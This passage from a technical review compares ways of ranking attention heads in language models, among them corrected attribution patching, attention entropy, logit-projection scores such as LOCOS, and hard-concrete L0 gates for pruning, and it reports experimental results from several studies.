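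The correction barely helped with facts. In all five models tested on them, the error after five steps was between 32% and 64%. Integrated gradients, which is exact with enough points along the path, still had an error of 63.91% in Pythia-410M with ten points. Either the loss curves too sharply for ten points to approximate it, or part of the error doesn't come from curvature.

Errors are much smaller for a typical head. In four models, the median error over all heads was between 4% and 7% with plain attribution patching and around 1% after one correction, though most heads have small effects.

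Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with their own implementation of AtP\*, which has no official code. For heads in Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4% with no correction, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with one second-order correction. These figures cover all heads on 20 prompts and don't show how AtP\* would do on the top five heads.

### Effects on the ranking

Attribution patching often ranked heads more accurately than it estimated the sizes of their effects. Zhang and Wang compared its rankings with those from activation patching using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of heads that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The value ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on names to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts. If there are no ties, the two methods agreed on the order of about 68% of pairs in the first case and 86% in the second. The setting with the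 highest τ still had a top-5 error of 51.71%, so the estimates can be badly wrong in size even when the ranking is mostly right.

One correction raised τ by at most 0.015, but it changed the ranking of a few important heads. In GPT-2 small on the name task, head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from 0) responds to repeated tokens. It ranks 7th by activation patching, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, making it the only head in the true top 20 missing from the estimated top 20. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true value, and moved the head up to 12th.

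The correction raised the overlap with the true list of the ten most important heads from 80% to 90%. On the year task in GPT-2 small, five steps raised the top-5 overlap from 70.1% to 83.2%. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the single correction that doubled the error also lowered the top-5 overlap.

### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that flags estimates likely to be wrong:

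reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇L|

The score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, so higher values mean less reliable estimates. For L4H11, the correction is 0.230 and the estimate is 0.174, so the score is 1.32. Zhang and Wang recommend checking components that score above 0.3.

They tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold at 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, so a flagged estimate was a little over twice as likely as average to be bad.

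The score was much higher for components that matter more. When Zhang and Wang sorted components by the size of δ, it was above 0.97 in each of the top three quarters, in every model they tested. The false alarms are therefore probably concentrated among components whose outputs barely differ between the two prompts.

Using the score to save compute is harder than it looks, because the score already contains the correction, and anyone who has computed it can apply one correction with no extra compute. The score is useful for deciding which heads to use more compute on, with either the five-step version or real patching.

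### Correcting an estimate or measuring the effect

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction and ten for the five-step version. Patching the head takes one forward pass and gives its exact effect, so the correction saves compute only if one calculation can cover every head.

They describe computing the single correction by calculating Hδ for all heads together and extracting each head's part. But H also includes interactions between heads, so each head's part includes its interactions with all the others, as if they had all been patched at once. The formula for a single head leaves those interactions out.

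In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier paper, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that these interactions can be very large. They compared each head's own curvature with the combined size of its interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares). With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B included, the interactions were 77 times larger for the median head.

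The follow-up's timings also favour direct measurement. On Qwen3-8B, computing one Hessian product took about as long as 15 exact patches run in batches. The 1,600 patches in that test took 14 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, patching all 1,152 heads takes about 10 seconds per prompt, or 17 minutes for 100 prompts. Longer prompts and larger models would take longer, but for whole heads in a model of this size, a researcher may not need an estimate.

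The same was true for neurons. In Gemma-2-9B on the name task, five-step correction of 256 neurons in a layer took 169 seconds and left an error of 1.313%. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates took 2.6 seconds and left 1.292%. Patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds and left no approximation error.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues use exact measurements to correct the estimates of components they haven't measured. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on errors having a pattern. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. For each layer, the method spends 256 exact measurements as follows:

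1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and pick 64 spread evenly over the list.
2. Patch these 64 and find the median error of their estimates.
3. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Adding one number to all the unmeasured estimates doesn't change their order, though. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement is in the estimated effect sizes. These tests did not include attention heads.

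Zhang and colleagues corrected the estimates for heads using errors that recur from prompt to prompt. They measured 1,600 combinations of head and prompt on 50 groups of prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and used it to correct the head's average effect on 100 new groups. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% in one model and 79% in the other. The second-order correction barely helped on the same task, although it was tested on different models with a different error measure.

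On the name task, the same method raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, probably because it measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. It therefore tended to measure a head only on prompts where that head's estimate was unusually high, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. On a third task, subject-verb agreement, the method produced no clear gain. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear improvement in identifying the ten most important heads on any task.

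Zhang and colleagues project that the correction needs between about 500 and 2,700 prompts to make up for the extra work of calibration. With 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was better than using the correction in all 12 settings they compared, and with 1,000 prompts it was better in ten.

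## Attention entropy, confidence and output size

The scores described so far require changing the model or computing a gradient. Four others can be computed for every head from one ordinary forward pass. Confidence and attention entropy measure how widely a head spreads its attention, and the size and direction of its output measure what it writes. However, a head can score highly on any of these without the model needing it.

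### Confidence and entropy

As before, let aᵢⱼ be the attention weight from token i to token j. Voita and colleagues define a head's confidence as its largest weight, averaged over tokens:

confidence = average over i of maxⱼ aᵢⱼ

They ignore the weight on the marker that ends each sentence, because it isn't a real word.

Entropy uses all of the weights:

attention entropy at token i = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

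The head's score is the average of this entropy over tokens. Suppose a head gives four tokens the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large weight contributes 0.03 to the sum and each small one contributes 0.046, so the entropy is about 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Four equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. The confidence is 0.97 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

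The two measures can rank heads differently. A head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. A head that gives one token 0.6 of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over 40 others is more focused by confidence, at 0.6, but much less focused by entropy, at 2.15.

Entropy also depends on the length of the text. Attention spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 1.39, and over 1,000 tokens it has 6.91. Choi and colleagues therefore divide by the logarithm of the number of tokens, so that every head scores between 0 and 1. A head with the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 then scores 0.12.

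### What attention weights leave out

A head's output at token i is the sum of the vectors aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, where W holds the head's learned matrices. The weight aᵢⱼ is only one factor in each term. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argue that the length of the whole term is a better measure of how much a head takes from a token:

contribution of token j = aᵢⱼ × ‖xⱼ W‖

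If xⱼ W is very short, the head can give token j nearly all of its attention and still take almost nothing from it.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads put large weights on punctuation and on the markers BERT adds to a text, such as the one separating two passages. Judged by the length of the terms, these tokens generally contributed little. On the separating marker, heads with larger attention weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

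These results support an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separating marker when it has nothing useful to collect. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can put its attention on a token whose vector is close to zero. A head that did this with the first token of a text would look very confident while writing almost nothing.

BERT also took less from common words because their vectors were shorter. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues compared tokens within heads and did not rank the heads themselves, but a ranking by confidence would miss this effect because it uses only attention weights.

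A natural fix is to score a head by its output norm, the length of its whole output vector. The norm depends on both the weights and the vectors, but not on whether the output points in a direction that matters for the answer. It also includes any part of the output that is the same on every input. In the earlier example of two heads that produce single numbers, head 1 has an average size of 3 and head 2 has an average size of 1, so the norm ranks head 1 first. Zero ablation also ranks head 1 first, but mean ablation ranks head 2 first.

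A logit projection takes direction into account:

logit projection = u · h

In direct logit attribution, a head's contribution is the dot product of h and u, where h is the head's output at the last token and u is the row of the model's final matrix that belongs to the answer token. To compare two possible answers, a researcher can replace u with the difference between their rows.

Three invented heads illustrate how far the four scores can differ. Each reads four tokens, and u is (0, 1).

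- Head X has weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The vector xⱼ W is (0.1, 0) for the first token and (4, 0) for the others.
- Head Y has equal weights, and every vector is (4, 0).
- Head Z has weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and every vector is (0, 1.5).

| Head | Confidence | Entropy | Output norm | Logit projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Y | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 0 |
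| Z | 0.40 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Head X has the highest confidence and head Y has the largest output norm, but only head Z adds directly to the answer. X or Y could still matter if a later layer uses their output.

### Confidence and relevance propagation

Voita and colleagues compared confidence with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the top answer and works backwards, dividing it among the components that produced it. If the logit is 10 and three sources contributed 6, 3 and 1, they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the relevance. Each source then divides its share among its own inputs in the same way, so the total stays the same at every step. A head's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all the numbers in its output, expressed as a share of its layer's total and averaged over every word the model generates.

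The method uses no gradients and treats the network as if it had no nonlinear activation functions. It can also give extreme values when contributions have opposite signs. If contributions of 6 and −4 add up to 2, their shares are 300% and −200%.

In a translation model's 48-head encoder, relevance was concentrated in a few heads per layer. Confident heads were generally also relevant, though Voita and colleagues judged this from charts and gave no correlation. Many of the heads that scored highly on both measures attended to the word before or after the current one, and all of these positional heads had a confidence above 0.8.

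The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which attends to the rarest words in a sentence but had low confidence. In the model trained on film subtitles, its largest weight fell on the rarest token in 66% of sentences and on one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words. Its confidence was low because that weight usually wasn't very large, and confidence measures only the weight's size, not which token receives it. A similar head dominated the first layer in all four models examined, which covered three target languages and two kinds of text.

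This comparison doesn't establish that confidence predicts the effect of removing a head, because relevance is itself an estimate.

### Low entropy as a reason to keep a head

Choi and colleagues use entropy to correct the gate-gradient score, which had led them to delete BERT heads that attended to sentiment words. Their combined score, HIES, is

HIES = α × G + (1 − α) × (1 − E)

where G is the gate-gradient score and E is the attention entropy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across heads. The number α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, a focused head with G = 0.1 and E = 0.1 scores 0.5, and a diffuse head with G = 0.4 and E = 0.9 scores 0.25. The gradient alone would rank them the other way round.

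They prove an upper limit on the gap between a pruned model's loss on new data and its loss on the data used for scoring. This limit rises more when the deleted heads have low entropy. That is a reason to expect focused heads to be worth keeping, although a higher limit does not mean that the gap is larger.

They tested the score on eight language-understanding tasks with BERT. The figures below are averages of the tasks' own metrics, such as accuracy and F1. The intact model averaged 86.80.

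| Heads pruned | Random | Entropy only | Gradient only | HIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

HIES beat the gradient score by 0.08 points at the lightest pruning level and 1.93 at the heaviest. The headline gain of 15.2% comes from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 59.48 to 68.52 with half of the heads removed. Choi and colleagues tuned α separately for each task and pruning level. Since an α close to 1 nearly reproduces the gradient ranking, tuning alone could account for some of the smaller gains. They also report average improvements of up to 10.54% across tasks on LLaMA-2-7B. On the vision-language model LLaVA, HIES did slightly worse than the gradient score at the lightest pruning level and better at heavier ones.

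Entropy alone did worse than random deletion at 30% and 50%. This result is hard to interpret because Choi and colleagues describe the baseline inconsistently. They say it deletes the heads with the lowest entropy first, but they name it after 1 − entropy, and the heads with the lowest 1 − entropy are the most diffuse. If the baseline deleted focused heads first, the result supports their theory. If it deleted diffuse heads first, focused attention is a poor guide to importance without the gradient.

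They also measured stability, meaning how closely the pruned model's answers match those of the intact model. On the grammar task with half of the heads removed, pruning by HIES gave 83.13% stability, compared with 40.84% for the gradient score. Pruning by entropy alone gave 81.21%, even though the resulting model was less accurate than the one pruned by the gradient score, so high stability is not good evidence that a model can still do the task.

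### Low entropy and retrieval

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, also keep the most focused heads, but to preserve one ability, retrieval. They studied three hybrid models, in which a minority of layers have attention heads and the rest are state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The models had to find one sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays.

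At each step, the program computed the entropy of every head's attention weights, kept the k heads with the lowest entropy and set the outputs of the others to zero. With all the heads removed, every model failed completely. Michalak and Abreu report near-perfect retrieval with about 15% of the heads kept (5 of the 32 in each of Jamba's attention layers), but they also say that Jamba's accuracy began to decline once fewer than 27 were left.

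They then tested Jamba with only those five heads per layer on other tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored six points below the intact model with the five heads and about 42 points below with none. But on simpler language tasks, it did slightly worse with the five heads than with none. Michalak and Abreu think this suggests that entropy is not the best way to choose heads.

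The experiment did not test keeping the same number of randomly chosen heads or keeping the most diffuse ones. It therefore shows that a small set of heads is enough for retrieval, but not that low entropy is what identifies that set. It also gives no fixed ranking of heads, because the program chooses them again as the model runs.

A separate experiment on the 2-billion-parameter RecurrentGemma tested concentration more directly. When heads could attend only to the target sentence while the model wrote the answer, retrieval accuracy was 85.7%. Also replacing each head's weights on that sentence with their average reduced accuracy to 3.7%. In the examples Michalak and Abreu inspected, the original weights had a sharp peak on the token the model needed to produce next, and averaging removed it. Retrieval evidently depends on how heads distribute attention within the right sentence, as well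 as on whether they attend to it.

### High entropy and wrong answers

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use entropy to predict whether a model's answer is right. They use a different version, based on the squares of the weights:

spread = 1 − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ²

One minus the sum of the squared attention weights is 0.06 for the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.75 for four equal weights. It also equals the trace of the softmax's matrix of derivatives, so it measures how sensitive the attention weights are to changes in the match scores. Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training should settle the attention patterns a model relies on for familiar material. Widely spread attention would then be a warning that the answer has little support in the training data.

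To test this, they used 1,000 trivia questions to compare five checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B. On the questions where the model improved most between two checkpoints, the spread fell relative to other questions. The effect was consistent but small, at about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging the spread over all heads separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.736, where 0.5 is guessing. This is an average over five models and five datasets, and the best competing method that needed no training reached 0.685. The results varied a lot between models, with averages between 0.80 and 0.82 for three Qwen3 models but only 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B.

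Ostmeier and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the separate values for each head. They used SHAP values, a kind of Shapley value, to measure how much each head contributed to the classifier's predictions. In OLMo-2-1B, the heads with the highest entropy contributed most.

This does not contradict the two studies that favour low entropy. A head that always attends to one token has a spread near 0 on every question, so its spread can't separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the model would fail without that head. The spread of a more diffuse head can vary more. Ostmeier and colleagues didn't remove any heads, so their result identifies heads that are useful for monitoring a model, which may not be the heads the model needs.

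| Study | Purpose of the score | Heads favoured | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Choosing heads to keep in a smaller model | Low entropy, combined with a high gate-gradient score | Performance after pruning |
| Michalak and Abreu | Choosing heads to keep for finding a sentence | Lowest entropy | Retrieval with the other heads set to zero |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Predicting whether an answer is right | Highest entropy | Accuracy of the prediction |

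### Scoring what a head writes towards the answer

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* also studies retrieval, but the model can't find the answer by matching it to words in the question. In the paper's example, the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower" and the answer is a person's name, "Yuki". One head might give "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 and add nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3 to that logit. A score based on attention would pick the first head, even though only the second contributes to the answer.

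The paper's method, LOCOS, splits each head's logit projection by the token it comes from and compares the passage that contains the answer with the rest of the text:

score = P − R × (tokens in the passage / tokens in the rest)

P is the total projection from the passage, and R is the total from everywhere else. If a 20-token passage contributes 1.5 and the other 2,000 tokens contribute 10, the score is 1.5 − 10 × (20/2,000) = 1.4. The subtraction stops a head from scoring highly just because its output favours the answer regardless of which tokens it attends to. The final score is an average over answer tokens in questions that the model got mostly right. The method requires knowing both the answer and where the passage is.

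The researchers tested the ranking on 800 new questions by removing the top heads and measuring ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. To remove a head, they replaced its query vector, which determines which tokens the head attends to, with an average query and left the rest of the head unchanged. With no heads removed, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| Ranking used to choose 50 heads in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L after ablation |
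|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention weights, with the same comparison between passage and rest | 0.148 |
| Older method, scored on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Older method, scored on the new task | 0.337 |

The older method counts how often the token a head attends to most is both in the relevant passage and the next token the model writes. Its best result, 0.292, is the strongest baseline the paper cites in its summary. But changing how attention weights are compared closes about half the gap to LOCOS, so the logit projection accounts for only the other half.

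The advantage of the projection also varies between models. In Qwen3-32B, ablating 50 heads left 0.077 with LOCOS and 0.346 with the attention version. The two methods were about equal in two other models, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention version did more damage, leaving 0.118 after 20 heads compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Only LOCOS caused severe damage in all six models.

Removing heads chosen for adding to the answer's logit could be expected to lower it, so as a control the researchers removed heads whose contribution came mainly from outside the passage. The model's answers barely changed. Removing the top heads left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts intact, but reduced accuracy on MuSiQue, another long-text benchmark, from 0.55 to 0.08.

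The ranking is less reliable for single heads. Its top ten shared only two heads with the top ten from activation patching in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. The paper therefore claims only that the selected heads matter as a group, not that each one is needed. Indirect effects may explain part of the disagreement, since patching includes what later layers do with a head's output and the projection does not.

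### Combining size and direction

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) multiply a logit projection by a measure of size. Their influence score is for a classifier based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model:

influence = logit projection × head's share of its layer × layer's share of the network

The projection uses the difference between the two labels, so a positive score means that the head pushes towards "attack". Each head's share is its closeness to the total divided by the sum of all heads' closeness. The closeness of a head output z to a total r is the length of r minus the distance between z and r, or 0 if that is negative. Lengths and distances are sums of absolute values. If r is (4, 2) and z is (3, 0), the length is 6 and the distance is 3, so the closeness is 3.

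Multiplying by the share counts size twice, because a longer output already has a larger projection. If two small heads have outputs in the same direction and one output is twice as long, that head's influence is four times as large. The share is also 0 for a head whose output points directly opposite to the total, so the score can miss a head whose output opposes the rest of its layer, even if that head has a large effect on the answer.

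L11H6, a head in the last layer, had the highest average positive score in all four groups of prompts, whether the classifier was right or wrong. That score averaged 0.13 on harmless prompts that the classifier labelled as attacks, compared with 0.03 on attacks that it caught. The same head also had some of the largest negative scores on other prompts, so averaging its signed influence over a mixed dataset would hide much of its influence on individual prompts.

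The small F1 losses reported earlier for this score come mostly from missed attacks. The test used 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. Removing the six heads with the highest influence on detected attacks made the classifier miss 257 more, compared with 161 for heads chosen by projection alone and 117 for heads chosen by size alone. When Bouger and colleagues chose heads on correctly labelled harmless prompts instead, removing those chosen by projection alone did the most damage. The classifier missed 273 more attacks, though it labelled 47 more harmless prompts correctly. Bouger and colleagues also warn that projections are less accurate for earlier layers, because later layers transform their vectors before the model computes its answer from them.

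## Learned gates with a penalty on open heads

Most of the scores described so far measure one head at a time, with the other heads in place. Another approach gives every head a gate, trains all the gates together by gradient descent, and adds a penalty for each gate that stays open. A gate closes if its head reduces the loss by less than the penalty, given which other gates are still open. Researchers can keep the heads whose gates stay open, or raise the penalty in steps and rank the heads by the penalty at which their gates close.

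### Why a program can't train the count directly

The training minimises

loss + λ × number of open gates

where λ is the penalty per open gate. Mathematicians call the number of non-zero entries in a list its L0 norm, so this is an L0 penalty. It costs the same for a gate at 0.3 as for a gate at 1, and so gives no reason to turn a useful head down.

An L1 penalty, which sums the gate values, can push a gate partway closed. In the earlier saturation example, the loss is log(1 + exp(−4g)). With an L1 penalty of 0.5, the total is lowest at a gate value of 0.49, which roughly halves the head's output. With an L0 penalty of 0.5, the total is 0.52 when the gate is at 1 and 0.69 when it is at 0, so the head stays fully open.

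Gradient descent can't use the number of open gates, because the slope of that count is zero everywhere except at a gate value of exactly 0, where the count jumps. Moving a gate from 1 to 0.99, for example, leaves the count the same. Trying every combination of open and closed gates isn't practical either, since 48 heads have about 281 trillion of them.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, start by making the gates random. Each gate is open with some probability, so the average number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly. The loss in each run of the model still jumps when a gate flips, because the gates are exactly 0 or 1.

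Existing ways to train hard gates have drawbacks. One method estimates the slope from random trials alone, but its estimates vary a lot. The straight-through estimator runs the model with hard gates but computes slopes as if the gates were smooth, which gives biased slopes. The concrete distribution replaces the hard gate with a random number between 0 and 1 that is never exactly 0, so the model never fully loses a head.

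### The hard-concrete gate

Their solution, the hard-concrete gate, can land exactly on 0 or 1 and still has a usable slope. Each time the model runs, the program sets the gate in four steps:

1. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the range from (0, 1) to (γ, ζ), which extends slightly beyond 0 and 1: s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ.
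4. Clip the result: g = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Training adjusts only the location parameter, log α. A higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the other three parameters are fixed. The temperature β controls the shape of the distribution, and γ and ζ stretch it so that the gate has a non-zero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1.

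Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. With log α = 0, four draws of u give these gates:

| u | s | Stretched value | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The noise u doesn't depend on log α, so once u is drawn, the gate is a deterministic function of log α and the gradient of the loss can pass through it. The gradient is zero when the gate value falls below 0 or above 1 and is clipped, but for values in between, the gradient can reach log α.

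The probability that the gate is open, meaning not exactly 0, has a simple formula:

P(open) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

For log α = 0, the probability that the gate is nonzero is sigmoid((2/3) × log 11) = sigmoid(1.60) = 0.83, so the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 in another 17%, and it is between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66%.

The full objective is

average loss over random gates + λ × Σ P(open)

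where the sum runs over all gates. Louizos and colleagues estimated the average loss from a single draw of the gates for each batch of data.

After training, the noise has to go. Louizos and colleagues set each gate to the value

g = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ))

They used these gates on the neurons and feature maps of image networks. Voita and colleagues, who applied the gates to attention heads, used a different rule for the final model. It sets a gate to 1 if the trained gate is more likely to be exactly 1 than exactly 0, and to 0 otherwise.

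| log α | P(open) | P(exactly 1) | Gate under Louizos's rule | Gate under Voita's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

The two rules give different results only for gates with middle values, and Voita and colleagues found that their gates ended up almost completely open or closed. They attribute this to the noise, which pushes the network away from middle values.

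### From gates to a ranking

Fitting the gates at a single penalty divides the heads into open and closed. To rank them, a researcher repeats the fit with increasing penalties and records the penalty at which each gate closes.

In the four-head example, taking the loss as minus the performance, the best set of open gates at each penalty is:

| Penalty λ | Open heads | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | A or B, and C | 6 |
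| 1 | A or B, and C | 6 |
| 3 | A or B | 4 |
| 5 | None | 0 |

D's gate closes first, even at a penalty of 0, because the model does better without D. The gate on either A or B closes at any penalty above 0, because the other head can serve the same function. C's gate closes when the penalty rises above 2, and the remaining gate on A or B closes when the penalty rises above 4.

For D, C and the first of the pair to close, these results match the leave-one-out effects of −1, 2 and 0. The other head in the pair also has a leave-one-out effect of 0 in the intact model, but its gate closes last. Training all the gates together therefore detects the pair's value, which removing heads one at a time misses. However, the method can't divide that value fairly between A and B. They are identical, but one ranks at the top and the other near the bottom. Which one ranks higher depends on the random noise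 and the starting values, and over many fits each would do so about half of the time.

The order in which gates close can be ambiguous even when no heads are identical. Suppose one head is worth 5 alone, two others are worth 8 together, and all three are also worth 8. With a penalty of 1 per open head, the pair is best, at 8 − 2 = 6 against 5 − 1 = 4 for the single head. With a penalty of 4, the single head is best, at 5 − 4 = 1 against 8 − 8 = 0 for the pair. The single head's gate is closed at a penalty of 1 and open at a penalty of 4, so it has no fixed place in the ranking.

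### Pruning a translation model

Voita and colleagues used hard-concrete gates in the 2019 experiment mentioned earlier, which pruned 38 of a translation model's 48 encoder heads and lowered its BLEU score by 0.15. They started from a fully trained English-to-Russian model, added the gates and continued training with the penalty. A second model, trained on film subtitles, lost only 0.25 BLEU with 44 of its 48 encoder heads removed.

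They also retrained the encoder's weights while the gates were closing. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't compensate for the missing encoder heads.

They then added gates to all 144 heads in the model, including the decoder's self-attention heads and its heads that attend to the source sentence. For comparison, they trained models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models.

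| Heads left in total | Of these, in the encoder | Of these, decoder-to-source | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 (full model) | – |
| 75 | 14 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 12 | 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 8 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 5 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The gates on encoder heads closed first, and the decoder-to-source heads were the most important overall. The pruned models were consistently better than models trained with few heads from the start. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has only a few.

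### How retraining changes what the gates measure

If the model's weights are frozen, a closed gate means that the model can do without the head, but if the weights keep changing, it means only that the model can learn to do without it. In the four-head example, suppose that with a little more training, A could also perform C's function. With frozen weights and a penalty of 1, C stays open because closing it raises the loss by 2. With retraining, closing C eventually doesn't raise the loss, so C closes, even though its leave-one-out effect in the original model is 2.

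Voita and colleagues found that with 17 encoder heads left, the model still had heads for every function they had identified. With fewer heads, some functions "drifted" to other heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too. A head that survives pruning may therefore be important for a function it didn't have in the original model.

The gates also affect what the model learns. When a gate is exactly 0, the head's weights get no gradient from that batch, so a head whose gate is often closed early in training learns less while the other heads adjust to its absence. A head whose gate closed early partly by chance can therefore become unimportant.

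*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) provides related evidence from gates on individual attention positions, which control which tokens a head can attend to. With the model frozen, trained gates gave a perplexity of 37.29, compared with 46.86 for random gates. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The trained gates reached the same perplexity in all three runs, each with a different random seed. The paper attributes this to freezing, which keeps the model and the gates from adapting to each other.

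### Choosing the penalty

The penalty controls the number of open heads only indirectly, and the relationship can be erratic. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, applied the method of Voita and colleagues to the 144 heads of BERT with many values of the penalty weight λ. As λ rose, the number of heads kept often went up and down instead of falling steadily. Raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number kept from 30 to 11. The model never kept more than 117 heads, however small λ was.

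These results are a problem for ranking heads by the penalty at which their gates close. The 19 heads lost in that one step would be nearly tied, and a head that closes at one penalty may be open again at the next. The ceiling of 117 is less surprising if BERT has many heads like A and B, since one of an identical pair can close at any penalty above zero.

The number of heads closed also depends on how long the gates are trained. In *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2021) used related random gates on a language model with 128 heads, which also do the work of the feed-forward networks. They had to stop training the gates after 16,000 of 80,000 steps because the penalty kept closing more heads. At λ = 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, the model lost 17%, 33% and 44% of its heads, and its perplexity rose from 23.24 to 23.45, 24.07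 and 24.85.

They needed three other changes to keep training stable. They raised the penalty gradually from zero over the first 4,000 steps and started each gate with an 88% chance of being open. They also scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to make up for the closed ones, so if half the heads were closed, the outputs of the others doubled. Leaving out all three changes raised the final perplexity by 1.48. The scaling helps pruning, but it is another reason why the result differs from removing heads from the original model.

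The same λ can also have different effects in different studies. At λ = 0.0014, Li and colleagues closed 133 of BERT's 144 heads. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) used a penalty of 0.01, about seven times as large, and closed only around 10% of the heads in two general language models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B, on English-to-French translation. They conclude that these models don't rely on a few specialised translation heads, unlike models trained only to translate. That may be right, but a result at one penalty is weak evidence for it, because a higher penalty might have closed many more heads.

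### Fixing the number of heads

Li and colleagues avoid the penalty altogether. In differentiable subset pruning, the researcher chooses the number of heads to keep, K, and the program learns which ones. Each head has one trainable number, its weight. The program sets the gates as follows:

1. Add random noise to every head's weight. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which makes picking the highest total equivalent to drawing a head at random with odds set by the weights.
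2. Divide the totals by a temperature τ and put them through a softmax, which gives each head a share of the first place.
3. Lower each head's total according to the share it has already received, and apply the softmax again for the second place.
4. Repeat until there are K rounds, then add up each head's shares to get its gate.

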